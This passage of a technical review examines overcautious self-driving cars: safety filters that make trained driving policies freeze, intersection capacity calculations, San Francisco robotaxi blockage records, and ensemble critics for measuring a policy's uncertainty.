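A filter also needs an assumption about what other vehicles will do next. Li and colleagues' filter assumes that they keep a constant velocity. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) instead uses a barrier function that assumes the vehicles ahead will behave in the worst possible way, because the car can't control them.

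A worst-case assumption can rule out a turn that would almost certainly be safe. In the earlier example of a five-second left turn, an oncoming car 90 metres away, travelling at 10 metres a second, would arrive four seconds after the turn ended. If the filter assumes that the driver might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared the whole way, the car could arrive in 5.1 seconds, travelling at about 25 metres a second. That leaves a tenth of a second to spare, so a filter with almost any safety buffer would forbid the turn.

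The forbidden region grows further when the planner has to allow for vehicles that the sensors can't see. *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (2023) describes a method that places a virtual car in each hidden stretch of lane, at the hidden position nearest the intersection, and assumes that this car will stop suddenly in the middle of the intersection. Methods like this restrict the car in a similar way to barrier functions, though not all of them use one.

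*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) simulated a car approaching a T-intersection where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. A baseline planner considered every place a hidden vehicle could reach over the planning horizon, without allowing for what the car would see as it approached. A vehicle at 15 metres a second could cover 45 metres in three seconds, so this region grew rapidly, and the baseline car always froze before the intersection.

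The paper's own planner took future observations into account. In one test, the car slowed down and then held its speed as it approached the intersection. It could keep moving because it could still stop if something appeared. In another test, a hidden vehicle came into view earlier, and the car stopped.

An engineer can also limit which worst cases the filter guards against. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that a car drives too defensively if it assumes that every hidden position contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. The paper proposes ignoring "unreasonable situations", such as a hidden vehicle travelling unreasonably fast. The car can then make progress, but the engineer accepts the risk that a hidden vehicle really is going that fast.

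Waiting at a blind corner can still be reasonable, as in the earlier hedge example. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) simulated a left turn in which a stopped vehicle blocked the car's view. The car waited until the view cleared, while a version given every vehicle's position could detect in advance that the way was clear.

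Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, studied a car passing parked vehicles that could hide a pedestrian. They found that even without worst-case assumptions, the car would still have to drive dramatically slower to avoid collisions.

### How often the filtered cars froze

Yu and colleagues measured how a fixed filter affects a trained policy. They applied the filter to every action, regardless of uncertainty, and ran 200 episodes of each of three manoeuvres. The table compares this version, which they call Dir-CBF, with a version of their system with no filter.

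| Manoeuvre | Frozen, no filter | Frozen, fixed filter | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, fixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.5% | 28.0% | 15.5% | 4.5% |
| Straight on | 3.0% | 48.0% | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| Right turn | 0.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Mean | 1.2% | 27.8% | 10.5% | 2.8% |

Over the 600 episodes, the version with the fixed filter had 46 fewer collisions and 160 more frozen drives. Every drive longer than 20 seconds counts as frozen, so the frozen rate includes some cars that were merely slow. For driving straight on, the success, frozen and collision rates add up to 107%, so some frozen drives must also have ended in a success or a collision.

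Worst-case assumptions can't explain this freezing because, according to the paper, the barrier ignores changes in other vehicles' states. If anything, that makes it too optimistic about them.

In their 2026 extension of this work, Li and colleagues trained policies with one of two kinds of fixed filter in place from the start. Both account for the car controlling its acceleration, which changes its distance from other vehicles only through its speed. The *truncated Taylor* filter estimates the next margin from the current margin, its rate of change and its acceleration, then applies the barrier condition with λ = 0.1. The *exponential* filter uses two decay rates instead of λ. The versions that use only these filters, without adjusting for uncertainty, are called Only-TTCBF and Only-ECBF.

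The truncated Taylor filter is the fixed filter from the report's first results table, where it froze the car in up to 88.1% of drives. The exponential filter froze it in 82.4% of random-destination drives and 83.5% of dense left turns. Without a filter, the car froze in 0.1% and 1.2% of these drives, respectively.

Despite all its waiting, the exponential filter was only slightly safer than no filter. With random destinations, its violation rate was 8.7%, compared with 10.1% for the unfiltered system. Only 17.6% of its drives didn't freeze, and nearly half of those ended in a violation. For the truncated Taylor filter, the share was a third. So besides waiting too often, the filtered cars drove much worse than the unfiltered ones when they didn't freeze.

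According to Li and colleagues, the cars fell into a "conservative deadlock" during training. A car that hardly moves avoids collisions, but it gathers too little varied experience of traffic for its policy to improve. This would explain why the filtered cars drove badly as well as slowly. It could also explain why the frozen rates are so much higher than in the 2025 experiment, where the policy had learned to drive before the fixed filter was added.

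But other things changed between the two studies, including the shape of the safety margin and the definition of freezing. A direct test would remove the filter from one of these policies after training. Normal crossing would then show that the filter had caused the problem, while continued bad driving would point to the training. Li and colleagues tested four ablated variants, but none had its filter removed after training.

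As with Recovery RL, a car could freeze after setting off. In tests, cars with fixed filters covered between 78.5% and 83.3% of their routes on average. In one dense left turn, the car with the truncated Taylor filter failed to find a gap, swerved right to avoid the traffic and ended up in a long standoff. Conflicting conditions could cause such a standoff even at λ = 0.1, which is not an especially strict setting.

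How the filters' settings were chosen also matters. The exponential filter's decay rates, 1.5 and 0.3 per second, were the pair with the lowest violation rate in a search over both. A search like this favours stopping, because a parked car causes few violations. In the long run, the chosen pair lets the margin shrink by only about 3% every tenth of a second, close to the strict setting of λ = 0.02 in the example above. According to the paper, λ for the truncated Taylor filter was chosen in a similar way. The fixed filters might have done much better if the search had been limited to settings that froze in, say, fewer than 5% of drives. The results therefore don't show that every fixed filter freezes this often.

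### Fixed filters that let the car through

Other fixed filters have interfered much less. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tested one at a simulated intersection without lights, using 100 cases each with three, four and five vehicles. Without the filter, 4, 12 and 15 of those cases ended in collisions. The filter prevented all of them, with intervention rates of 8%, 21% and 38%. If those rates count cases, the filter intervened in about twice as many cases as would have ended in collisions, which is well short of constant braking.

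Xu and colleagues' filter doesn't depend on the policy's uncertainty either. It predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route after the proposed action, rather than looking just one step ahead. It applies the barrier condition to the smallest margin along that prediction. If the vehicles start in a state from which braking is safe, braking always passes the test, so at least one action is always permitted. The filter also uses the vehicles' exact rectangular outlines, so narrow gaps remain usable.

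Policies protected by this filter had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than that of 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recorded roundabout traffic. However, the method assumes that all the automated vehicles cooperate and share their positions and routes without delay. A car among human drivers has to predict where the others are going, and its filter would need wider margins to allow for prediction errors.

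A theoretical result also suggests that a filter's strictness is to blame for lost performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that a policy trained with a sufficiently permissive filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy, provided that the filter stays on when the car drives. The paper therefore recommends training and deploying with the most permissive safety filter available. At an intersection, such a filter would block only the actions that could actually lead to a crash, and it can identify those only as well as it can predict the other drivers.

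## Can overcautious cars cause traffic congestion?

A car that waits too long at an intersection delays its own passengers, but it delays other people only if someone is behind it. A lasting queue forms only if vehicles arrive faster than they can leave. Whether cautious policies lead to congested roads, as Zhang and colleagues claim, therefore depends on the traffic as well as the policy. Traffic engineers have a standard method for calculating how much waiting can occur at an intersection before a lasting queue forms.

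### From a waiting car to a queue

Suppose drivers on a minor road have to give way where it meets a main road. Each waits for a long enough gap between main-road vehicles. The *critical gap* is the shortest gap, in seconds, that a driver accepts. Several cars can go through a long gap one after another, and the *follow-up time* is the interval between their departures.

Troutbeck and Brilon, in *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, use these two times to calculate the minor road's *capacity*, the highest rate at which vehicles can leave it:

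$$\text{capacity}=\frac{q\,e^{-q t_c}}{1-e^{-q t_f}}$$

Here *q* is the number of main-road vehicles that pass per second, *t*꜀ is the critical gap and *t*𝒇 is the follow-up time. The formula comes from counting the cars that fit into each gap. If main-road vehicles pass at random, a gap lasts at least *t* seconds with probability *e*^(−*qt*). One car needs a gap of *t*꜀, two cars need *t*꜀ + *t*𝒇, three need *t*꜀ + 2*t*𝒇, and so on. The average number of cars per gap is therefore

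$$e^{-q t_c}+e^{-q(t_c+t_f)}+e^{-q(t_c+2t_f)}+\cdots=\frac{e^{-q t_c}}{1-e^{-q t_f}}$$

Multiplying this by *q* gaps per second gives the capacity. The formula is often named after the engineer J. Harders. A project of the US highway research programme NCHRP compared sixteen models and recommended Harders' for intersections where only the minor road has to stop.

Suppose 800 vehicles an hour pass on the main road, one every 4.5 seconds on average, and the follow-up time is 4 seconds. With a critical gap of 6.5 seconds, about 24% of gaps are long enough to use. Each usable gap lets through 1.7 cars on average, so the capacity is about 320 vehicles an hour. If the critical gap is 10 seconds, only 11% of gaps are long enough, and the capacity falls to about 147.

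Suppose 250 vehicles an hour arrive on the minor road. With the shorter critical gap, queues form but clear again, while with the longer one, the queue grows by about 103 vehicles an hour until traffic eases. If the overcautious drivers also followed one another 6 seconds apart instead of 4, capacity would drop further, to about 118 vehicles an hour.

The same caution does not cause congestion on a quiet road. With 200 main-road vehicles an hour, the capacity is about 700 vehicles an hour for the shorter critical gap and 576 for the longer one, both far above 250.

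These figures assume that the flow on each road is constant, that main-road vehicles pass at random, and that all waiting vehicles behave alike, with the same critical gap each time. Troutbeck and Brilon call these assumptions unrealistic. Differences between drivers lower capacity, while inconsistency in each driver's behavior from one gap to the next and more realistic spacing between main-road vehicles raise it. Troutbeck and Brilon report simulations from 1991 in which these effects largely cancelled out. A second common formula, in which the number of cars per gap rises smoothly with the gap's length, gives capacities of 331 and 152 in the example, so the choice of formula matters little.

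### When only some of the cars are overcautious

Overcautious automated cars would share the minor road with human drivers, at least at first, and the formula can be extended to cover this mixture. At a capacity of 320 vehicles an hour, each car spends an average of 11.2 seconds at the front of a continuous queue, compared with 24.5 seconds at a capacity of 147. Under the same assumptions, the mixture's hourly capacity is 3,600 divided by the average of these times in seconds, weighted by each group's share of the queue.

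| Share of waiting cars that need a 10-second gap | Capacity per hour | Queue with 250 arrivals an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 320 | Clears |
| 10% | 287 | Clears |
| 25% | 248 | Grows by about 2 an hour |
| 50% | 202 | Grows by about 48 an hour |
| 100% | 147 | Grows by about 103 an hour |

In this example, the queue grows without limit once about 24% of the waiting cars are overcautious. A smaller share can still nearly double the average delay on a road that is already close to its capacity, even though the queue clears. An approximation in Troutbeck and Brilon gives an average delay of about 51 seconds when every driver needs 6.5 seconds, and about 98 seconds when one car in ten needs 10.

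This is the best argument that overcaution causes congestion. It depends on drivers being unable to overtake the waiting car and on the critical gap staying at 10 seconds. Before applying the result to an actual driving policy, engineers would need to measure that policy's critical gap.

Frozen rates don't measure congestion, because the experiments by Hoel and colleagues in 2020, Yu and colleagues in 2025, and Li and colleagues in 2026 each evaluate only one controlled car.

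Whether a car counts as frozen also depends on the time limit. In the 800-vehicle example, another of Troutbeck and Brilon's formulas gives the average wait for a car that arrives to find no queue. The wait is 8 seconds if the car needs a 6.5-second gap and 27 seconds if it needs a 10-second gap. Under Yu and colleagues' 20-second limit, the car that needs a 10-second gap would often count as frozen, even though it would eventually have crossed.

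Engineers can't observe a driver's critical gap directly. They know only that it lies between the longest gap the driver rejected and the gap the driver finally accepted. Researchers could estimate a policy's critical gap from the same two measurements in a simulator. They could also test the policy on a series of controlled gaps, which is hard to arrange with human drivers on a real road.

### What traffic simulations have varied

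Several traffic simulations vary the number of automated cars rather than how cautious they are, and the cars are designed to move efficiently. These simulations therefore don't directly test whether overcautious cars cause congestion.

*Stochastic Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* is one example. *Stochastic Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) simulated two roads that merge without signals, in a zone 430 metres long. Connected vehicles exchange data with each other or with roadside equipment, which a lone car at an intersection can't rely on. At 800 vehicles an hour, average travel time fell steadily as the share of these vehicles rose:

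| Share of connected automated vehicles | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23.9 s |
| 40% | 22.4 s |
| 60% | 22.3 s |
| 80% | 21.2 s |
| 100% | 20.4 s |

Automated vehicles can also help the human drivers around them. *Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Isolated Signalized Intersections* (2021) presents a method for planning automated vehicles' speeds as they approach traffic lights. Speeds fluctuated less as the share of these vehicles rose, especially above 60%. When the share passed 70%, the average delay of human-driven vehicles fell by about 4 seconds. Overall traffic improved once more than 20% of vehicles were automated, even though each automated vehicle planned its own movements.

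That kind of smooth driving can look cautious, because a car that avoids sudden speed changes may hold back when the driver behind would have accelerated. But slowing down early for a red light loses little or no time, since the car would have had to stop anyway, whereas refusing a safe gap makes the car and everyone behind it wait for another one.

Changing the share of automated vehicles may also have almost no effect on throughput. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) varied the share from 0% to 100%, with 20 simulations of each mix. Throughput stayed between 55.6 and 56.25 vehicles a minute. The highest figure had a standard deviation of 7.05, so a difference of less than one vehicle a minute means little. The paper suggests that the intersection was already near capacity.

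These results are evidence against any general claim that more automation means more congestion. They provide little evidence about overcaution, because none of the experiments made the automated cars refuse gaps they could safely have taken. A result for cars that plan their merges together doesn't apply to a car with a strict safety filter.

*A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) has a more suitable design. It compares three driving strategies at the same intersection without traffic lights, at varying traffic densities. One uses responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules from the 2017 paper that proposed ignoring "unreasonable situations". Another lets vehicles request the right of way from vehicles that hold it, which grant it half the time. In the third, vehicles cooperate. The simulation measures total delay, and throughput over 20 minutes.

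Researchers could adapt that design to test overcaution by keeping a single strategy and varying only its strictness, for example the barrier setting λ or the cost limit *d*. They would also mix these cars with human drivers in different proportions. Based on the worked example, overcaution should have little effect on a quiet road but sharply increase delay as arrivals approach the capacity.

### San Francisco's records from 2022 and 2023

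Real driverless cars have blocked traffic, and San Francisco recorded many of the early cases. In 2022, the city's emergency managers began noticing 911 calls about driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes. Most of the cars belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), a letter from the city's transport agency to state regulators, counted 92 such incidents between May 29 and December 31, 2022. Of these, 88% were on streets with public transport and 19% were in intersections. In 15% of cases, several Cruise cars stopped in a cluster and blocked more than one lane.

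The letter describes the effect on public transport in unusual detail:

- On September 22, a Cruise car blocked a bus for about 21 minutes, with 19 travellers affected. The bus went out of service.
- On September 23, five Cruise cars blocked both directions of Mission Street. A bus with no way around them lost at least 13 minutes, which affected 45 riders.
- On September 30, a Cruise car nearly collided with a light rail vehicle, then stopped across both tracks for about 7 minutes. This held up 140 riders.

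SFMTA thinks a human driver who made the same mistake as the car on September 30 would probably have backed up and let the train pass. The delay came from both the car's decision to stop and its failure to move out of the way after a driving error.

A blockage can also affect traffic long after the car has moved. SFMTA cites a case study of the Market Street subway in which one 15-minute delay could cause two and a half hours of residual congestion. Roads can behave similarly. If a car blocked the minor road in the earlier example for 20 minutes, about 83 vehicles would queue behind it. Once the car left, with ordinary drivers, the queue would shrink by only about 70 vehicles an hour, so it would take a little over an hour to clear.

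Reports of incidents involving Cruise and its competitor Waymo rose in 2023. *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning Department, 2023) records 24 incidents in January, 29 in February, 93 in March and 87 in April. These figures include other problems, such as cars driving into emergency scenes, so they don't count only stops. The companies were also expanding their driverless operations, which would raise the number of incidents even if the cars drove no worse.

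By September, there had been more than 600 incidents of interference with traffic, transit or emergency services, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2023). The two companies had driven about four million driverless miles in the city, so there was about one reported incident every 6,700 miles. The true rate was probably higher, since many incidents would have gone unreported. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) noted that the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly.

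The records document obstruction but don't establish how much of it came from overcaution, because cars also stop for technical reasons unrelated to misjudging a gap. Vice's *San Franciscans keep calling 911 about baffling self driving car behavior* attributed many of Cruise's blockages to software crashes and cited an anonymous employee's letter warning that the company regularly lost contact with its cars. *San Francisco pushes back on self driving cars* also describes several incidents in which Cruise cars clogged roads after losing their connection to the company's servers.

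Cruise defended the stops as an appropriate and safe response. SFMTA objected that avoiding an imminent crash doesn't demonstrate safe driving if the car created the danger. That dispute is hard to settle without knowing what each car could observe and what else it could have done.

The city's May 2023 filing contains one stronger hint of unnecessary caution. It cites the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, as saying that many crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended an automated car appeared to follow sudden and unnecessary stops. But the statement doesn't measure how much such stops delay traffic.

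### Stops in 2025 and 2026

Crash reports from Waymo provide more recent evidence of excessive caution. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Of those 48 Waymos, 24 were waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, as any driver should, and only six were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. The review concluded that human drivers caused most of the crashes, but that Waymo's mistakes were almost always ones of excessive caution.

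In October 2025, a routing error sent a self-driving car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles drove around it over about two minutes. A fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

The stopped car was not part of that collision. The simulation studies score only the controlled car, so a crash between two other vehicles might not count, and the stop would look safe. The known causes were the routing error and a car that could not continue, so this incident doesn't show that a policy had overestimated the danger of driving on.

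A case in Culver City, California, looks more like a policy hesitating at an intersection. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reported in March 2026 that Waymo cars repeatedly got stuck while turning right at the same intersection, forcing drivers behind them to change lanes. Repeated failures at one location would fit a policy or filter that rejects a particular turn, but also a mapping error, and FOX 11 did not establish the cause.

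Other stops had different causes, or causes that the reports don't identify. More than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them in fast-moving traffic. Police gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The same article mentions that Waymo cars stopped during a San Francisco power outage in December 2025. Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns* describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin on March 1, 2026, but doesn't give a reason for the stop.

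Waymo cars got stuck after San Francisco's fireworks on July 4, 2026, and some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* attributes this to traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures. It puts the number of cars at around a dozen, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports dozens. The stranded cars may then have made the existing congestion worse. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted the state about Waymos adding to the traffic problems that night.

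Smaller incidents were still common. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that San Francisco bus drivers had logged more than 100 problems with Waymos. The engineering professor Missy Cummings estimates that each delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. City officials had come to think that the cars work well except in unusual conditions, where they fail. That pattern would be consistent with epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't show how the cars decide when to stop.

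These accounts show that a stationary driverless car can hold up buses, trains and other drivers, whatever made it stop. None of them attributes a stop to a policy trained with safe RL or to a control barrier function. The evidence that overcautious gap choices cause queues still comes mainly from the capacity calculation.

Citywide congestion figures can't show whether overcautious driving slows traffic, because robotaxis can also add traffic by driving more miles, even if they drive confidently. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) quotes a San Francisco report that attributes about half of the city's increase in congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing, and predicts that driverless services will have a similar effect.

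In its January 2023 letter, SFMTA asked the state to collect the number of unplanned stops per driverless mile and the total time those stops blocked traffic lanes. These figures would measure obstruction on real roads much better than a count of 911 calls. To identify overcaution, regulators would also need the reason for each stop and a record of the gaps in traffic that the car did not take.

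## How can a policy measure its confidence in an action?

To make a filter's strictness depend on confidence, engineers must first measure how far to trust the policy's estimate of an action. Most of the driving methods described here do this by training several critics and measuring how much their estimates differ.

### Why one critic is not enough

A standard reward critic estimates the value of each action as a single number. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring this estimate closer to a target, which combines the reward the car received with the critic's estimate for the next state. The estimate does not indicate how many of these adjustments contributed to it.

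Suppose the critic gives the same value, 0.8, to crossing ahead of the familiar hatchback and crossing ahead of the unfamiliar horse-drawn cart. The car can't use the training error to distinguish the two when it has to decide, because calculating that error requires knowing what happened next.

Engineers could instead estimate confidence by counting how often similar situations appeared in training. But *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a simple linear problem to show that such counts can be a poor guide to uncertainty about reward. For example, a purple hatchback may be rare in the training data, but its colour doesn't affect whether the self-driving car can cross safely.

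### Building an ensemble

An ensemble replaces the single critic with several that learn the same task. Where data are plentiful, training pushes all the critics toward the same answer. Where data are scarce, many answers fit equally well, so differences between the critics can remain. Engineers create those differences in three steps:

1. They give each critic its own random initial weights.
2. They train each critic on a different sample of the car's experience, a technique called *bootstrapping*. Hoel and colleagues, for example, gave each new experience a 50% chance of entering each critic's memory.
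3. They add a *random prior network* to each critic. This second network has random weights that never change.

The estimate of critic number *k* is then the sum of its two networks:

$$Q_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)+b\,p_k(s,a)$$

Training changes only *f*ₖ. The random prior network *p*ₖ stays fixed, and the number *b* sets its influence.

Bootstrapping alone isn't enough, because it can only produce disagreement that comes from the data. Osband and colleagues give the example of an environment with no rewards. Every reward in the data is zero, so all the critics may learn to predict zero, even in states that none of them has encountered.

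To see how the prior networks help, suppose *b* is 1 and there are two critics. For crossing ahead of the hatchback, their prior networks output 0.3 and −0.2. The value of this crossing in the data is 0.8, so the trainable networks learn to output 0.5 and 1.0, and both sums are 0.8. For the cart, the prior networks output −0.4 and −0.1. The trainable networks have not learned to cancel these numbers, because there are no data for this case. If they still output 0.5 and 1.0, the critics' estimates are 0.1 and 0.9.

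Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure matches exact Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for updating beliefs from data. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Hoel and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper that if the scale *b* is too small, the critics' estimates barely differ in unfamiliar traffic, and if it is too large, the trainable networks have difficulty cancelling the priors even in familiar traffic.

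The choice of training target also affects how much the critics disagree. The value of approaching an intersection depends on the value of crossing it, so critics that disagree about the crossing should also disagree about the approach. Osband and colleagues train each critic on its own estimate of the next state's value, which preserves this link. Li and colleagues train all their critics on the ensemble's average estimate, which may hide some disagreement about what happens later.

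Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that critics with different initial weights disagree when training hasn't yet fitted them properly to the data, as well as when there is too little data. More training on the same data could reduce the disagreement caused by poor fitting.

### Turning disagreement into a number

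The 2020 intersection study measured disagreement with the *coefficient of variation*:

$$c_v=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the estimates}}{\text{mean of the estimates}}$$

Suppose five critics estimate the value of going at 0.80, 0.82, 0.78, 0.81 and 0.79. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.014, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. In a less familiar situation, they estimate 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7. The mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the coefficient is about 0.39. In the 2020 study, the coefficient was typically around 0.04 after training, and the threshold for too much uncertainty was 0.2.

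The ratio is misleading when the mean is close to zero. If we subtract 0.79 from each of the first five estimates, they become 0.01, 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.00. The spread of the estimates is unchanged, but the mean is now 0.01 and the ratio rises from 0.02 to 1.4. This can happen in the 2020 study, where an action that is equally likely to earn the reward of 1 or the crash penalty of −1 has a value near zero.

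A negative mean causes the opposite problem. If the five widely spread estimates all change sign, the coefficient is −0.39, which passes a test that only requires a value below 0.2. Dividing by the absolute value of the mean would fix this, but not the problem with means near zero.

The 2021 study uses the variance of the estimates, which has neither problem but depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the variance a hundred times larger, so engineers have to reset the threshold whenever they rescale the rewards.

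Both measures can also exaggerate the uncertainty that matters for a decision. Suppose the five critics value going at 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.7, and waiting at 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6. Their estimates of how good the situation is vary widely, but all five give going a higher value than waiting. A threshold on the coefficient would still reject going. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by calculating the share of critics that give the learned policy's action a higher value than a baseline policy's action. If the baseline action is waiting, the share in this example would be 100%.

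A measure can also cover the whole situation instead of one action. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines the critics' disagreement across all available actions. The combined measure could help identify unfamiliar situations, but it can't show that the policy has a reliable estimate for waiting and an unreliable one for going.

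### Separating chance from missing data

The critics described so far estimate an average reward, so their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. It doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty, such as whether the driver of a familiar hatchback will yield. To measure that, engineers use a *distributional* critic, which predicts the range of total rewards that could follow an action.

Such a critic can represent the range by its quantiles, the values that mark off the worst 10% of outcomes, the worst 20%, and so on. To learn the 10% value, training penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The estimate therefore settles where about one outcome in ten falls below it.

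Osband and colleagues use a coin to show how this range differs from uncertainty about an estimate. With more flips of a fair coin, a belief about the probability of heads narrows around 0.5, but a prediction of the next flip stays split between heads and tails.

An ensemble of distributional critics can measure both kinds of uncertainty. Li and colleagues separate them with the *law of total variance*:

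$$\mathrm{Var}(Z)=\mathbb{E}_M\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid M)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}_M\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Z\mid M]\bigr)$$

Here *Z* is the total reward that follows an action, and *M* is the model that predicts it, in practice one of the critics. The first term is the average spread within each critic's prediction, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the variance of the critics' mean predictions, which estimates epistemic uncertainty.

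Suppose two critics each predict the outcome of a crossing that earns 1 for success and −1 for a crash. The total variance is the average variance of their predictions plus the variance between their means. For the hatchback, both critics predict even odds, so each prediction has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the total is 1 + 0 = 1. For the cart, one critic predicts certain success and the other a certain crash. Each prediction has a variance of 0, but the means are 1 and −1, so the total is 0 + 1 = 1. Although the totals are equal, more data would help only with the cart, where the critics disagree.

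Li and colleagues apply the same idea to the worst quarter of outcomes. Their epistemic term is the variance between the critics' CVaR values, and their aleatoric term is the average variance within each critic's worst quarter. Differences between the critics' estimates of how well a crossing might go therefore have no effect on these terms if their estimates of the bad outcomes match.

### Ensemble quantile networks

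The 2021 study by Hoel, Wolff and Laine combined distributional critics with random priors and bootstrapping, and applied the result to driving. In their method, ensemble quantile networks (EQN), ten critics each predict a distribution of rewards. The method calculates two numbers for the chosen action:

- For epistemic uncertainty, it takes the mean of each critic's distribution and calculates the variance of the ten means.
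- For aleatoric uncertainty, it averages the ten distributions quantile by quantile and calculates the variance of the result.

The policy counts as confident only if both numbers are below their thresholds. Otherwise, the vehicle stops before the intersection if it still can.

EQN's aleatoric estimate differs from the one in the law of total variance because EQN averages the distributions before it measures their spread. Suppose one critic predicts a fixed outcome and another predicts a standard deviation of 2. Their variances are 0 and 4, so the average variance is 2. The averaged distribution has a standard deviation of 1, so its variance is 1. EQN can therefore give a lower aleatoric estimate when its critics predict different amounts of spread.

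Separate thresholds show which kind of uncertainty causes delay. Hoel and colleagues tested EQN on a simulated truck that had to cross dense traffic with a partly blocked view. The table gives each threshold as a standard deviation.

| Aleatoric threshold | Epistemic threshold | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
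| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Nearly all the extra delay came from the aleatoric test. The epistemic test added only 1.7 seconds, about the same as the variation between training runs, and no collisions remained. This traffic resembled the training data, so the epistemic test should rarely have stopped the truck. Better confidence estimates may not cure overcaution, since a policy can estimate the role of chance well and still wait a long time because of it.

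### How many critics are enough?

Li and colleagues tried ensembles of three to ten critics. Moving from three to five noticeably improved the success rate and lowered the violation rate. Using seven or ten critics did not consistently improve results further, and some results got worse.

Adding critics should bring diminishing returns. If the critics' estimates were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation calculated from them would typically be off by about 46% of its true value with three critics, 34% with five and 23% with ten. Going from three critics to five would therefore reduce the error about as much as going from five to ten.

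But Li and colleagues measured how well the car drove, not how well disagreement identifies unfamiliar situations. Hoel and colleagues compared ensembles of 3, 10 and 30 critics that predicted only average rewards. Ensemble size made little difference to driving in familiar traffic, but larger ensembles gave better uncertainty estimates when the crossing vehicles drove faster than any in training. Five critics may therefore be enough for Li and colleagues' system but not for every task.

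Extra critics also take computing time. On a desktop computer, Hoel and colleagues trained a single standard critic in 12 hours, a single distributional critic in 24 and the ten EQN critics in 96. The extra time is more manageable once the car is driving. Li and colleagues' system took an average of 21.9 milliseconds per decision on a powerful graphics card, and its five critics used about 9 of those. The critics' running time grows almost linearly with their number, so using ten instead of five would add roughly 9 milliseconds. The system has 100 milliseconds for each decision.

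### When critics agree and are wrong

Critics in an ensemble usually learn from the same simulator, with the same reward and the same description of the traffic. If every simulated driver brakes when the car pulls out, all the critics will learn that pulling out is safe. A real driver who doesn't brake may look like the simulated ones until it is too late to avoid a crash, so the critics will agree that pulling out is safe when it isn't. Adding more critics won't help, because the training data contains no drivers who fail to brake.

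Agreement among critics also doesn't mean that an action is safe. Under the 2020 study's rewards, ignoring discounting and jerk, a value of 0.80 corresponds to a 10% chance of a crash. The five critics with a coefficient of only 0.02 agree closely on this value, but few engineers would accept the risk.

Li and colleagues' measure can even fall as danger rises. If a crossing has a 50% chance of a crash and both critics predict this correctly, the worst quarter of outcomes consists entirely of crashes. These outcomes have no spread and the critics agree about them, so the total uncertainty is zero. The policy should avoid this crossing because its CVaR is so low, but the uncertainty estimate alone does not show the danger.

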